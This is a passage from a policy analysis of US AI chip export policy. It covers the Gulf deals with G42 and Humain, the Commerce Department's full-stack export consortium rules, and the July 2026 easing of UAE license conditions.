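David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the broadest claims. At Davos in January 2026, he said that Trump's May 2025 visit "set the tone for everything" (Combs 2026, *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*). He then spoke of a framework for "friends and partners in the Gulf", so "everything" may have meant cooperation with the Gulf rather than exports worldwide. Two months later, he described the decision to sell chips to the UAE as a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard (Combs 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). Both remarks came well after the order, so they are better evidence of how the administration came to present the Gulf deals than of what its officials had in mind when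 they wrote the policy.

People outside the administration have used stronger words. In October 2025, Bloomberg's reporters gave their own assessment that the UAE deal "could serve as a blueprint" for American policy on AI abroad. Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador, said in a May 2026 speech published by the UAE Embassy that "we intend to be a model for others", a description in which the UAE has an obvious interest. Chavez notes that The Wall Street Journal also used "blueprint" for a planned South Korean data center involving the American developer Reflection AI, so the Gulf deals were not the only candidates for a template.

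Not everyone in the administration thought the UAE deal was a good example. The Star reported that officials had at one point planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year, and that some felt the United States got too little in return for raising the limit to 500,000. Some also thought the security conditions were too vague. At the June hearing, Lutnick described the agreement as "not a legally-binding commitment" but a framework for further work. No chips had been delivered under the deal when Trump signed the order, so officials could point to it as a sign of demand for American AI, but not as a tested way to export it.

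### Older origins of the policy

The Gulf deals came two months before the July 2025 order, but that timing alone doesn't show that they caused the policy. When the deals were made, a replacement for the Diffusion Rule was still in the works, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, so there was no general policy for them to follow.

But work on the Action Plan had begun before the Gulf trip. Trump had ordered the plan in the early days of his second term, according to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*. By May 19, Krishnan expected the plan within four to six weeks and expected it to include a part on promoting American companies across the full stack, TBPN Digest reported. That was only four days after the Abu Dhabi announcement, so the White House could hardly have derived that outline from the Gulf deals, though it could still have revised the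 details.

The financing system is older still. Congress provided for the Economic Diplomacy Action Group in a 2019 law, during Trump's first term, and President Joe Biden established it by memorandum in June 2024. The agencies behind it were already supporting digital projects abroad. Consensus Drift lists a $50 million American investment in 2024 in Cassava Technologies, which runs fiber networks and data centers across Africa, and a $66.1 million loan guarantee in 2025 for a national data center in Côte d'Ivoire. The guarantee is worth less than half a percent of the lowest cost estimate for Stargate UAE, but it is much closer than the UAE deal to what the order offers, because it uses American public finance to make a project easier to fund.

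The reasoning behind such support comes from the contest over 5G mobile networks, in which the Chinese company Huawei won customers with the help of state-backed finance. The first Trump administration responded with the Clean Network, a campaign to get other countries to use telecom suppliers that Washington trusted, and proposed financing to help them do so. The Biden administration drew on the same experience in its "digital solidarity" strategy, in which it promised that the United States would be the partner of choice for emerging economies building digital infrastructure. Chavez sees the export program as an extension of both, on the principle that a country will turn down a Chinese supplier only if it has a credible alternative. The order's mix of finance and diplomacy fits that principle.

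Chinese companies may also have inspired the full-stack package. Huawei and Alibaba market "AI in a box", which reportedly combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and pretrained models for customers with little technical expertise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes these bundles in *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025). The bundles resemble the order's package more than any of the Gulf deals do, since the Gulf buyers assembled their projects from several suppliers. But CNAS was writing in December 2025, and its account does not show that the order's drafters had these bundles in mind in July.

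Officials were thinking about competition with Huawei. According to Combs, Sacks said of the Gulf the week before the order, "We don't want to create demand for Huawei." In May, Sacks had told Fox Business that China would have loved to make the Gulf deals itself (*Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*).

The May 2025 agreements also had a forerunner in the Gulf, the 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42. Divyansh Kaushik, an analyst at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, pointed to that deal as the template, according to TBPN Digest's *National security advisor Divyansh Kaushik on AI diffusion to the Gulf* (2025). The deal was made with the Biden administration's support, and it already had an American-run cloud and an Emirati partner that was cutting its ties to Huawei. Its security contract was firmer than anything the two governments had made public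 by July 2025. If the export policy's idea of American-run clouds did come from the Gulf, it was at least a year older than Trump's visit.

Opposition to the Diffusion Rule is the most convincing explanation because it accounts for both the Gulf deals and the order. Trump's advisers thought Biden's limits on chip sales had needlessly offended friendly countries. Lutnick told the Senate that Poland's prime minister had come to complain about the country's low tier. In July, Sacks blamed Biden's export controls for holding back the Gulf's AI ambitions, as Combs (2025) reported in *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'*. The Diffusion Rule had sorted the world into three tiers, and the Action Plan came close to reversing that approach by extending its offer to "all countries" willing to join an American alliance.

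Sacks and Krishnan also compared AI to the personal computer market, where Microsoft won by building the largest ecosystem of users and partners. On that view, the United States should sell widely and early, so that customers build on American technology and find it hard to switch. Selling to the Gulf first and then creating a program for other countries followed naturally from this strategy.

On the day the Action Plan came out, CNAS (2025) wrote that the Gulf deals and the end of the Diffusion Rule "foreshadowed" the change in strategy and that the plan "codifies" it. The same officials made the deals and then wrote the policy, with the same aims. The deals may have given these officials more confidence or sped up their work, but the administration would probably have adopted a very similar export policy without them.

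## What counts as a full-stack export package

A full-stack package is a single offer to a foreign buyer that covers all five layers of the AI stack listed in Executive Order 14320. The order did not specify which companies could supply the layers or how much of a package had to be American. The Commerce Department set those rules in April 2026, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. Companies had until June 30 to submit packages, and in November Commerce approved, or "designated", the first 33.

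A consortium is a team of companies that makes a joint offer. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that can supply the complete stack to one or more foreign markets, and it can apply without a buyer. The Department of Commerce puts the approved packages on what it calls a menu, which American officials show to foreign governments and companies. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one foreign deal. It needs to cover only the layers that the deal requires, according to the department's *AI Consortia*. The April call covered only pre-set consortia and left the rules for on-demand ones for later.

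### The five layers

The table lists the layers as Commerce defines them. Its hardware and data examples come from Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025).

| Layer | What it includes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | Nvidia or AMD chips, Dell servers, Amazon or Microsoft cloud services |
| 2. Data | Tools to collect, clean, move and label data | Scale AI's labeling tools |
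| 3. Models | Large general models or specialized ones | OpenAI's GPT models |
| 4. Security | Protection for the models, the data and the systems they run on | Software that detects attempts to steal a model |
| 5. Applications | Products that use AI for a particular job | A program that helps doctors read X-rays |

Commerce promised to interpret these layers "expansively". Cloud services count as part of the first layer, so a company can provide that layer without shipping chips abroad. The business software company Salesforce leads one of the 33 approved packages. According to *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026), the package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture on American infrastructure, and uses Informatica to manage data. Its Agentforce platform gives customers AI agents that run on Salesforce's own xGen models or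 on other companies' models. The program can support both this kind of export, which a foreign ministry could probably use without building a data center, and one like Stargate UAE, which consists mostly of data centers.

A pre-set consortium must offer all five layers, but the April call allows any individual sale to include just some of them. "Full-stack" therefore describes what the sellers can supply, and a buyer can still order only cloud services and a model.

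### Who can lead and join a consortium

One American company, the anchor member, leads each consortium, submits its proposal and deals with the Commerce Department. The anchor must be organized under US law, have its main place of business in the United States and have experience selling abroad. An American subsidiary of a foreign company does not qualify, so neither Samsung's US arm nor an American branch of G42 could be an anchor.

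The other rules on membership are loose. A consortium needs no particular legal form, and Commerce set no minimum or maximum number of members. A company can join several consortia and play a different role in each. Commerce expects members to have agreements with each other but only encourages the anchor to submit evidence of them, according to the department's *FAQs*.

In each layer, the company that provides the largest share by value must be a member. Commerce measures goods at their factory price and services at their contract value. For example, if Nvidia's chips were the most valuable part of the hardware layer, Nvidia would have to join, but a firm that supplied only the network cables could remain an outside supplier.

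Foreign companies can be members too. They can be the main supplier in the data, security and application layers, because Commerce requires no American ownership there. For example, a German cybersecurity firm could provide the whole security layer of a package for Brazil. The rules are stricter for hardware and models.

Companies from "countries of concern" cannot take part in any layer. In Consensus Drift, Chavez lists these countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and adds that the program's main target is China. The ban covers companies that are incorporated or have their main place of business in one of these countries, or that are majority-owned by that country's government, firms or citizens. It applies to consortium members, their subcontractors, and local partners that install or maintain the system in the buyer's country.

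The ban depends on a company's location and ownership, not its past business with China. The Emirati state effectively controls G42, so the company's earlier ties to Huawei would not exclude it. Commerce could still raise those ties when it separately assesses a proposal's national security risks.

Commerce does not completely exclude Chinese hardware. A consortium must disclose any product or service in the hardware layer that comes from a company in a country of concern, which would be pointless if no such product were allowed. Commerce apparently bans Chinese companies as participants but allows some Chinese parts, such as a power supply inside a server, as long as the consortium reports them.

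### The 51 percent rule for hardware

Commerce presumes that a package's hardware is American enough if US content makes up at least 51 percent of the hardware layer's total value. US content is the share of value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and services connected with the manufacturing.

The 51 percent applies to the layer as a whole, so equipment with a high American share can make up for equipment with a low one. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

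| Hardware | Price | US content | Value of US content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $700 million | 45% | $315 million |
| Other equipment | $300 million | 70% | $210 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | 52.5% | $525 million |

The servers on their own would fall short, but the other equipment lifts the total just above the threshold.

The most valuable part of an AI server is its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and earns a large profit on each. But Commerce counts value from manufacturing, and its definition is unclear about whether chip design is a "service associated with the manufacturing". If design doesn't count, a chip from a Taiwanese factory might have almost no US content, even though an American company designed and sold it.

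The American share in the invented example depends heavily on this. If chips account for $500 million of the $700 million spent on servers, and Commerce accepts 40 percent of their price as American because of the design work, the chips contribute $200 million. The rest of the servers contributes another $115 million, which gives the table's total of $315 million.

If Commerce counts none of the chips' price as US content, the servers' US content falls to $115 million, and the whole package drops from 52.5 percent to 32.5 percent. To reach 51 percent, the consortium would need Commerce to count at least 37 percent of the chips' price. If Commerce counted none of it, the consortium would have to add about $974 million of equipment with 70 percent US content, nearly doubling the size of the package.

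Buildings could cause a similar problem. Commerce did not list them in the hardware layer in its April call, but the program's website includes data centers and cooling systems. Building a data center shell in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh is largely local work. If the cost of the shell counted, the American share of a package like Stargate UAE would fall further.

Commerce has given itself ways around these problems. A consortium only has to make "reasonable efforts" to show that it meets the threshold, and if Commerce learns that the share is too low, it may ask for adjustments. The call is inconsistent about proposals that remain below the threshold. In one passage, Commerce treats the 51 percent share as a requirement that it can lift only by granting an exception for a foreign company, but it later writes that a proposal below the threshold is "not automatically disqualified". Reaching 51 percent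 does not guarantee approval either.

The more lenient reading is probably closer to how Commerce applies the rule. Nearly all leading AI chips come from Taiwan, so a strict reading would have ruled out many packages built around them.

### Who can supply the models

American people or companies must own and control at least 51 percent of the entity that holds the rights to a model, and no country of concern may own or control that entity. For other participants, the ban applies to majority stakes, but the rule for models omits the word "majority." A smaller Chinese stake might therefore disqualify a model if it gave the investor control.

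Commerce made an exception for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers set during training) so that others can download and run the models. A package can include a foreign-owned open-weight model if a qualifying American company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it.

The exception does not cover models from countries of concern. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) points out that this rules out DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Commerce would reject a package containing DeepSeek's model even if an American company ran it on American servers in an American data center. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) highlights the exclusion of Chinese companies and technologies in its title.

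The French developer Mistral shows how the rules work for an allied country. An American company can include a Mistral model in a package for any country if Mistral has published the model's weights. A model whose weights Mistral has kept private fails the ownership test, and an American company can include it only with special permission and only in France.

Humain's models also fail the ownership test, because Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the company. Humain could publish a model's weights and let an American partner run it, but it would give up much of the control that makes a national model attractive. Otherwise, it would need the same special permission as Mistral.

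### What designation brings

Proposals go first to the National SI Center, which Commerce called the National AI Center in April. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes the office as the main national gateway for exporting these technologies.

The office first checks whether a proposal is complete, which should take 14 business days. Commerce then consults other departments and aims to decide within 60 days. It does not score or rank proposals, and it can approve any number. The decision depends on whether a package is in the "national interest", which the call does not define.

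The Department of Commerce can refuse a proposal if, for instance, the members don't meet the ownership rules or someone connected with a member is under criminal investigation over export controls, according to its FAQs. A rejected consortium can revise its proposal and resubmit it.

An approved package receives one or more of the following benefits, when officials consider it to be in the interest of the United States:

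- **Advocacy:** American officials introduce the companies to foreign governments and may support their bids for particular contracts.
- **Publicity:** Commerce can present the package at its events.
- **Priority license review:** BIS gives priority to export license applications connected with the package.
- **Financing referrals:** Commerce passes requests for loans, guarantees or insurance to the government's finance agencies as a priority.

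Commerce says it does not promise a license, financing, any particular form of advocacy or a foreign buyer. It can support a rival consortium, or a company outside the program, in the same market. Companies pay for their own proposals and remain subject to antitrust law, which matters because a consortium may include competitors.

The benefit of priority license review depends on the destination. It would do little for sales to approved Emirati companies, which no longer need a license for AI chips. It could help much more with sales to Saudi Arabia, where Humain waited half a year for its first large approval. But priority review does not change the standard that BIS applies.

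Financing referrals are harder to value. *America's AI Exports Program*, a submission to Commerce from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation can together provide about $305 billion over six years. That is less than half of what IFP expected America's largest cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026 alone. The money also has to cover projects in energy, transportation and other fields. The Export-Import Bank's leaders have signaled that they could spend all of its remaining $100 billion on energy and critical minerals.

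The agencies can still help individual projects. A loan guarantee lowers the buyer's borrowing costs, and insurance against war or expropriation can attract private lenders that would otherwise stay away. Poorer countries could benefit, and Humain might too, now that it is looking for outside investors.

### National Champion Enterprises

A National Champion Enterprise is a foreign company that Commerce allows, as an exception, to be the largest supplier in the hardware layer, to supply the models, or both. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the same departments that review other proposals and find that the company's participation advances the US national interest. The consortium must name the company in its proposal and explain why the United States would benefit. The consortium still needs an American anchor member, so a national champion cannot lead it.

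A company counts as a national champion only in packages for its home country. GPPi gives the example of Mistral, which could supply the models in a package for France but could not do so as a national champion in a package for Germany.

Chavez argues in Consensus Drift that this provision codifies the G42 and Humain deals. The argument rests on a pattern the two deals share, in which a local champion anchors the project in its own country while American technology and security requirements shape the rest of the stack. This pattern describes the general arrangement well but fits the details less closely.

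The main difference is that G42 and Humain were mostly customers in the 2025 deals. Buying American chips does not require national champion status, which is for companies that supply part of a package. G42 would need the status only if it sold computing power or models to other Emirati customers as part of an American package. Even then, it would need the status for hardware only if it supplied the largest share of that layer by value. In Microsoft's data centers in the UAE, Microsoft runs the cloud and G42 owns the buildings, so Microsoft might well be the largest supplier.

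Humain is a closer match. It runs a cloud on Nvidia chips, sells computing power to Saudi customers and develops its own models. In a package for Saudi Arabia, it could plausibly be the champion for both hardware and models. But an American company would have to lead the consortium, and Humain leads its Nvidia project itself. The provision therefore seems to codify the role the two companies want in their home markets more than it codifies the chip purchases that made up most of the Gulf deals.

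The provision restricts both companies outside their home markets. G42 could be a national champion in a package for the UAE, but not in one for Egypt or India. Chavez writes that this would also keep Microsoft and G42's plans for Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia from qualifying for the program. Chavez sees the limit as an advantage because it stops a foreign company from using American diplomatic support to expand across a region.

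That conclusion is probably too strong, because G42 can join a package for any country as an ordinary member. If Microsoft supplied most of the hardware layer in a package for Kenya and the models were American, G42 could provide applications or a smaller share of the infrastructure without needing an exception. The limit would block only a plan in which G42 was the largest hardware supplier or provided its own models. Customers in India could also use American clouds that run in Abu Dhabi, since an American company would then be the main supplier.

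According to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Opens 'AI Export Program' to Foreign Firms*, the provision also seems to reflect in part comments submitted in 2025 by Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, South Korea's two big memory chip makers. Both companies sell worldwide, so a status that applies only in South Korea would not help them much elsewhere, but they had an obvious reason to ask for a larger foreign role in the hardware layer. The Gulf deals and the Korean comments may both have influenced Commerce, and the provision is general enough to suit either.

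### The case for bundling

Selling the layers together is meant to prevent a country from buying American chips and then using Chinese technology for everything else. IFP warns that selling hardware alone gives Chinese companies an opening to put their own platforms and applications on top of it. Saudi Aramco's interest in Chinese models is an early sign of this.

Supporters also expect a complete package to spread American rules. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that a country that builds its hospitals, power grids or financial system on American AI adopts American standards for privacy, security and accountability by default. It argues that this choice becomes "nearly impossible to reverse" once the infrastructure is in place.

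This is more convincing for some layers than others. A hospital that has moved its records to one company's cloud and trained its staff on that company's software would find it expensive to leave. Models are easier to replace. Salesforce's package lets agents run on several companies' models, which suggests a customer could change models without rebuilding the rest of the system. A bundle may therefore protect American cloud providers and application companies better than it protects American model developers.

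Bundling can also simplify a purchase. A government with few AI specialists may not know which data tools work with which models, or how to secure them. With a complete package, it can leave those choices to the consortium. Huawei and Alibaba already appeal to such customers with ready-made bundles, and an American company that sells only one layer has no equivalent.

### Why buyers may want only parts

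Supporters of bundling count the difficulty of leaving as a benefit, but it also gives buyers a reason to hesitate. IFP writes that most countries "want American technology, but not American dependency". It expects countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria to keep their options open between Washington and Beijing.

The Gulf buyers spent heavily on American technology but chose their own combinations of layers of the stack. If rich and friendly buyers did so, others will probably want to as well.

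IFP proposed several changes while Commerce was still designing the program. One was to count cloud services run by American companies as exports under the program, and ideally to prefer them in countries that are not close allies. It gave four reasons:

- Customers can often start at once in an existing data center, while a new one can take years to build.
- Providers can add capacity as demand grows.
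- Customers pay for the service continuously, so the relationship lasts longer than a single sale of hardware.
- The American operator can check who its customers are and cut off access if necessary.

Microsoft has this last power in the UAE, while Nvidia lacks it at Humain's sites.

Many governments restrict the transfer of data abroad, and some want the machines behind American-run clouds to be on their own territory. For those countries, IFP recommends local data centers and confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while processing it. This would give a country more control over its data and the site, but the country would still depend on an American company for the cloud service.

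IFP also wanted packages to vary in size. It thought the executive order was written for exports on the scale of whole data centers, which many developing countries do not need or cannot yet use. IFP argued that companies should match projects to real demand, citing Microsoft and G42's planned one-gigawatt data center in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. Smaller packages could win customers before their needs grow and compete with Chinese companies, which have trouble supplying very large numbers of advanced chips but can combine modest quantities with other infrastructure.

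IFP also recommended letting American companies apply alone. It argued that large companies could supply the full stack without partners, and that consortia made it unclear who was responsible and how the members would share costs and risks.

The April call largely met these objections. Commerce included cloud services in the hardware layer, set no minimum size for a package and allowed customers to buy only some of the layers. Because it also set no minimum number of consortium members, a large company may be able to apply alone. Naming an anchor member gives the government a single point of contact but does not settle how members divide their losses if a project fails.

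The remaining burden falls mainly on specialized companies. Suppose a small American company sells software for reading medical scans, and a foreign hospital group wants to buy it. To get the program's support through a pre-set consortium, the company would have to find partners for hardware, data, models and security, even if the hospital group already had all four.

### The on-demand phase

The program addresses that problem with on-demand consortia. Commerce set applications to open on November 30, 2026, and companies can apply for a single deal without offering the full stack, Stan reported. The medical software company could then apply with only the layers the hospital group wants.

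On-demand consortia bring the program closer to how the Gulf deals worked. Each of those deals had a known buyer and specific products, and none began with a team with a complete stack ready to sell. If Humain wanted to buy another 18,000 Nvidia chips with the program's support, an on-demand consortium would be the natural choice.

Buyers that do not yet know what they need will benefit less from on-demand teams, which can form only around an identified opportunity. IFP found that many governments have high ambitions for AI but no clear idea of how they would use it. Pre-set packages may be a better starting point for them, provided that some are small enough.

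It is also uncertain which eligibility rules will apply to on-demand deals. The 51 percent hardware share would be hardest to meet in a sale of mostly Taiwanese-made chips, because it would include little other equipment to raise the average. The ownership test for models would not apply to a deal that included no model.

That last possibility weakens the original reason for bundling. A consortium could sell servers to a state oil company and leave the other layers to the buyer. The oil company could then run DeepSeek on the servers, unless the license or the sales contract prohibited it.

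## Security conditions on exported chips, and their removal for the UAE

Security conditions are rules on how a buyer may house, use or share exported chips, which the buyer must accept to get them. The Commerce Department attached such conditions in November 2025, when it first let G42 buy a large number of American chips. In July 2026 it exempted G42 from the license requirement, and the conditions ended with the license, after less than eight months.

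### What can go wrong with chips abroad

Inspectors can check for diversion, the most familiar risk, by visiting a data center and counting the chips. A server with 72 of the latest Blackwell chips weighs more than a ton, so a smuggler would find it easier to intercept chips on their way to a data center than to remove them from one.

Remote access is harder to detect. A Chinese company can rent time on the chips, perhaps through a subsidiary or a reseller in another country, and a visiting inspector will still find every chip in place. Only customer records would show the rental. BIS did not control cloud services until November 2026, so before then the US government could prevent such rentals only through license terms or by relying on a contract between companies.

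Thieves can also steal an AI model without taking any chips. A model's weights are stored in a file, and a trillion weights take up roughly one to two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file can run the model elsewhere. This is a risk at Stargate UAE, where OpenAI and its partners plan to run models in buildings that G42 owns.

Chavez adds a slower risk called "drift", in which a licensed site gradually moves away from American safeguards until it is effectively beyond US oversight. In Chavez's hypothetical example, a Gulf operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, then some power and cooling, then another building on the same campus. Each step looks minor and complies with the rules, but the result is a much larger site that no American official has reviewed as a whole.

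### License terms

An export license is the US government's most direct tool for securing exported chips. BIS can write conditions into the license, punish violations and refuse the next shipment. For instance, the September 2024 approval for Microsoft's site in the UAE came with limits related to China.

In October 2025, Chavez expected the licenses for G42 and Humain to ban Chinese technology and personnel from the sites and to require the companies to keep logs, submit to audits and admit American inspectors. Inspections would mainly help against diversion, and logs against remote access. The ban would make it harder to steal a model. None of these conditions would limit the size of a site.

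Very little is known about the conditions Commerce actually imposed a month later. According to Just Security, the department described them as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". US law generally keeps the details of export licenses confidential. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that under earlier authorizations, certain Emirati companies developed compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion.

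These headings cover most of the risks but don't show how strict the rules were. For example, the public cannot tell whether G42 had to admit inspectors or how often it had to report. But Just Security writes that export licenses limited China's remote access to data centers in the UAE, so the conditions probably included some restriction on Chinese customers.

Even strict terms give the US government little view of a site's daily operation. Chavez warns that officials may learn of a violation only after the damage is done. They can then revoke a license, but doing so is expensive and politically difficult when the project is a multibillion-dollar campus with American partners.

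### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

The security contract for Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 is called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although both parties are companies.

Neither side has published the text, but Chavez pieced together its main terms from public reporting:

- G42 checks the identity of its customers and excludes Chinese entities.
- The companies follow US export control law, raise their security standards and guard against diversion.
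- A joint compliance committee is meant to meet every quarter to review risks and check that both sides are keeping their commitments.
- Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it does not depend on Emirati courts.

Microsoft has also considered a "vault within a vault", which would isolate the chips and model weights from the rest of the data center, physically and in software. This is one of the few measures in the Gulf deals meant specifically to prevent model theft.

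The contract has an advantage over a license because Microsoft runs the cloud and can monitor its use daily. But enforcement depends on Microsoft acting against a company in which it owns a stake, in a country where it is investing billions. Microsoft would probably act on a clear violation, since its reputation in Washington matters more to it than one partnership, but it has less reason to search hard for ambiguous violations.

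The agreement also does not require some of G42's best-known steps to distance itself from China. G42 removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and began screening business partners against a US government list of restricted parties. Chavez describes these as voluntary decisions, made under geopolitical pressure, that went beyond the contract. If G42 reversed them, Microsoft might have no claim against it.

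### Validated end users

The US government already had a standard procedure for trusted data centers when the Gulf deals began. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User status. A company with this status could receive advanced chips and most other controlled equipment for a data center without a new license each time, provided it accepted audits and reporting requirements.

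The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Commerce never enforced, split the status into "universal" and "national". A company with national status would have had its own limit on computing power in each host country, according to a Q&A that the Bureau of Industry and Security published that month. Of all the tools, this limit came closest to addressing drift directly, because it capped a company's total and not just its next shipment.

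Chavez found no Gulf company with validated status in October 2025. The requirements may have been too strict, or the governments may have preferred custom deals for projects this important. Chavez also doubts that the status would have let Washington see clearly who was using the chips or which models they were training.

The table shows how far each tool reaches.

| Risk | License terms | Microsoft–G42 agreement | Validated end-user status |
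|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Strong, if inspectors can visit | Covers systems that Microsoft runs | Strong, through audits |
| Remote access by Chinese companies | Only if the terms restrict customers | Strong, through customer checks | Weak, with little view of who uses the chips |
| Theft of model weights | Depends on the security terms | Some protection, especially if Microsoft isolates the weights | Depends on the security requirements |
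| Drift | Weak, since each license covers one quantity | None known | Strong only in the 2025 version, which Commerce never enforced |

### G42 and China

The case for strict conditions depends partly on how far G42 can be trusted, and the evidence is mixed. Chavez sees the company's break with Huawei and other Chinese firms as a sign of serious intent, but notes that reports still raised the possibility of chips reaching Chinese companies.

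Some in the US government still had doubts after the November 2025 approvals. Just Security writes that the State Department hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei. Members of Congress repeated warnings from US intelligence agencies about the UAE's wider relationship with China.

Neither Chavez nor Just Security describes a known case of G42 passing American chips to China. Their evidence is about whom G42 has dealt with. Only a first batch of chips arrived before Commerce lifted the license requirement, so the company has had little chance to build a track record.

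### What changed in July 2026

The rule that moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5 appeared on July 14, 2026, and took effect retroactively from July 10.

Under the usual policy, that move would have ended the chip license requirement for every ordinary buyer in the country. BIS prevented this with a special provision, published in the Federal Register, that keeps the requirement for the UAE unless the company receiving the chips and all end users of the chips are on an approved list.

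| Buyer in the UAE | License for advanced AI chips | Access to the broader license exception | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Not needed | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed | Yes | None |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | Does not apply |
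| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Needed | No | Does not apply |

The broader exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, lets approved buyers receive, without individual licenses, some military items, satellites, and equipment for uses such as oil production and civil nuclear power. For the American cloud companies, the main benefit is that they can bring in controlled equipment for their data centers, such as thermal cameras for security.

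The rule mostly gives buyers more license exceptions to use, and many of those exceptions have their own conditions. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that much of the early press coverage missed these limits and described military goods, satellites and AI hardware as license-free for the whole country.

Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, the company's ability to follow export rules, and its record of doing so. Unlike the validated end-user program, the list has no published security requirements. The Defense and Energy departments, which can review ordinary license applications, have no stated role in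 the decision.

### Which conditions lapsed

The rule doesn't mention the conditions in earlier licenses, but a general provision of US export regulations releases exporters and foreign buyers from a license's conditions once the same items no longer need a license. Just Security likewise writes that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions Commerce imposed on earlier shipments. The change would also have ended the conditions on Microsoft's licenses, but Microsoft's contract with G42 does not depend on a license and should still apply.

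Some legal limits remain. Sending advanced chips from the UAE to China still requires a license. So does selling them to a company with a Chinese parent, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had restated in May, so a Chinese firm could not buy them for its own data center in Abu Dhabi without a license. Sellers also break the law if they go ahead with a deal knowing that a violation is likely.

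Diversion remained illegal, but the US government lost its special means of detecting it at G42's sites. BIS still has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities. It may learn something from the companies' records, but probably much less than it could have demanded under a license.

Remote access was a bigger gap, because export rules define an end user as someone who receives and ultimately uses an item, and a cloud customer never receives the chip. From July until a new rule in November, G42 could apparently have rented computing power to a Chinese company without a license. The main obstacles were G42's own policies and its contract with Microsoft.

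Commerce also gave up the chance to review G42's growth. The company no longer has to apply each time it wants more chips, so Commerce cannot stop a site from expanding or ask for better security as the site grows. Drift was already a risk when officials reviewed each shipment separately, and it is a greater risk now that they don't have to review G42's shipments.

### Why Washington did it

The official reasons for easing the controls are mostly about the alliance. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites decades of cooperation against Iran and its partners, and the UAE's status since September 2024 as a Major Defense Partner. It also says the UAE played a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, lists the defense partnership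 and the UAE's support in that operation as the main reasons.

BIS also calls the UAE the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. On security, it cites the country's own export controls, which it considers a model for the region.

The UAE's main new offer reportedly concerned the ownership of G42. Just Security writes that Emirati officials promised the company would "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors". The rule appears to build on that promise. G42 and Core42 lose their approved status on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise, and they will have to apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then.

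As Morgan Lewis notes, the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. G42 could move its legal headquarters, sell a majority of its shares, or do both, with different effects. American ownership would give US authorities more ways to demand information, but it would not change who guards the buildings or checks the customers unless the new owners also replaced the management.

Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. If that is right, Commerce gave up conditions on how G42 uses its chips and received a promise about who will own G42.

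### The dispute over the change

Supporters can argue that the old rules were a poor fit because they required chip licenses for the UAE on the basis of its missile technology listing. *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says the rules treated a close security partner on paper "like a serious diversion risk". It describes the change as recognition that the UAE is a trusted part of the American technology supply chain.

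The change also makes sense because American companies would control four-fifths of the UAE's chips under the 2025 plan. There is little reason to spend months reviewing whether Microsoft can be trusted with its own servers. Licensing had been slow even for buyers with the president's support, and if American sellers are too slow or demand too much, the UAE may turn to Huawei. Chavez thinks leaving the Gulf market to China would be worse than accepting some risk of leaks, which no foreign project can avoid completely.

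These arguments work well for the eight American companies but less well for G42. BIS could have exempted Microsoft and Amazon and kept licenses for G42, or it could have made G42's place on the list depend on inspections and customer checks. Either option would have sped up most of the trade. BIS was willing to distinguish between buyers, since MGX still needs licenses.

Just Security makes the most detailed case against the rule. It argues that the change leaves the US government with less information and less legal authority, making it easier for Chinese companies to use American chips through data centers in the UAE and harder to protect model weights. It also argues that control over computing power is one of America's most valuable assets, and that the administration gave it up for very little in return. The article suggests that the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner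 may have helped the UAE, but doesn't show that they affected the decision.

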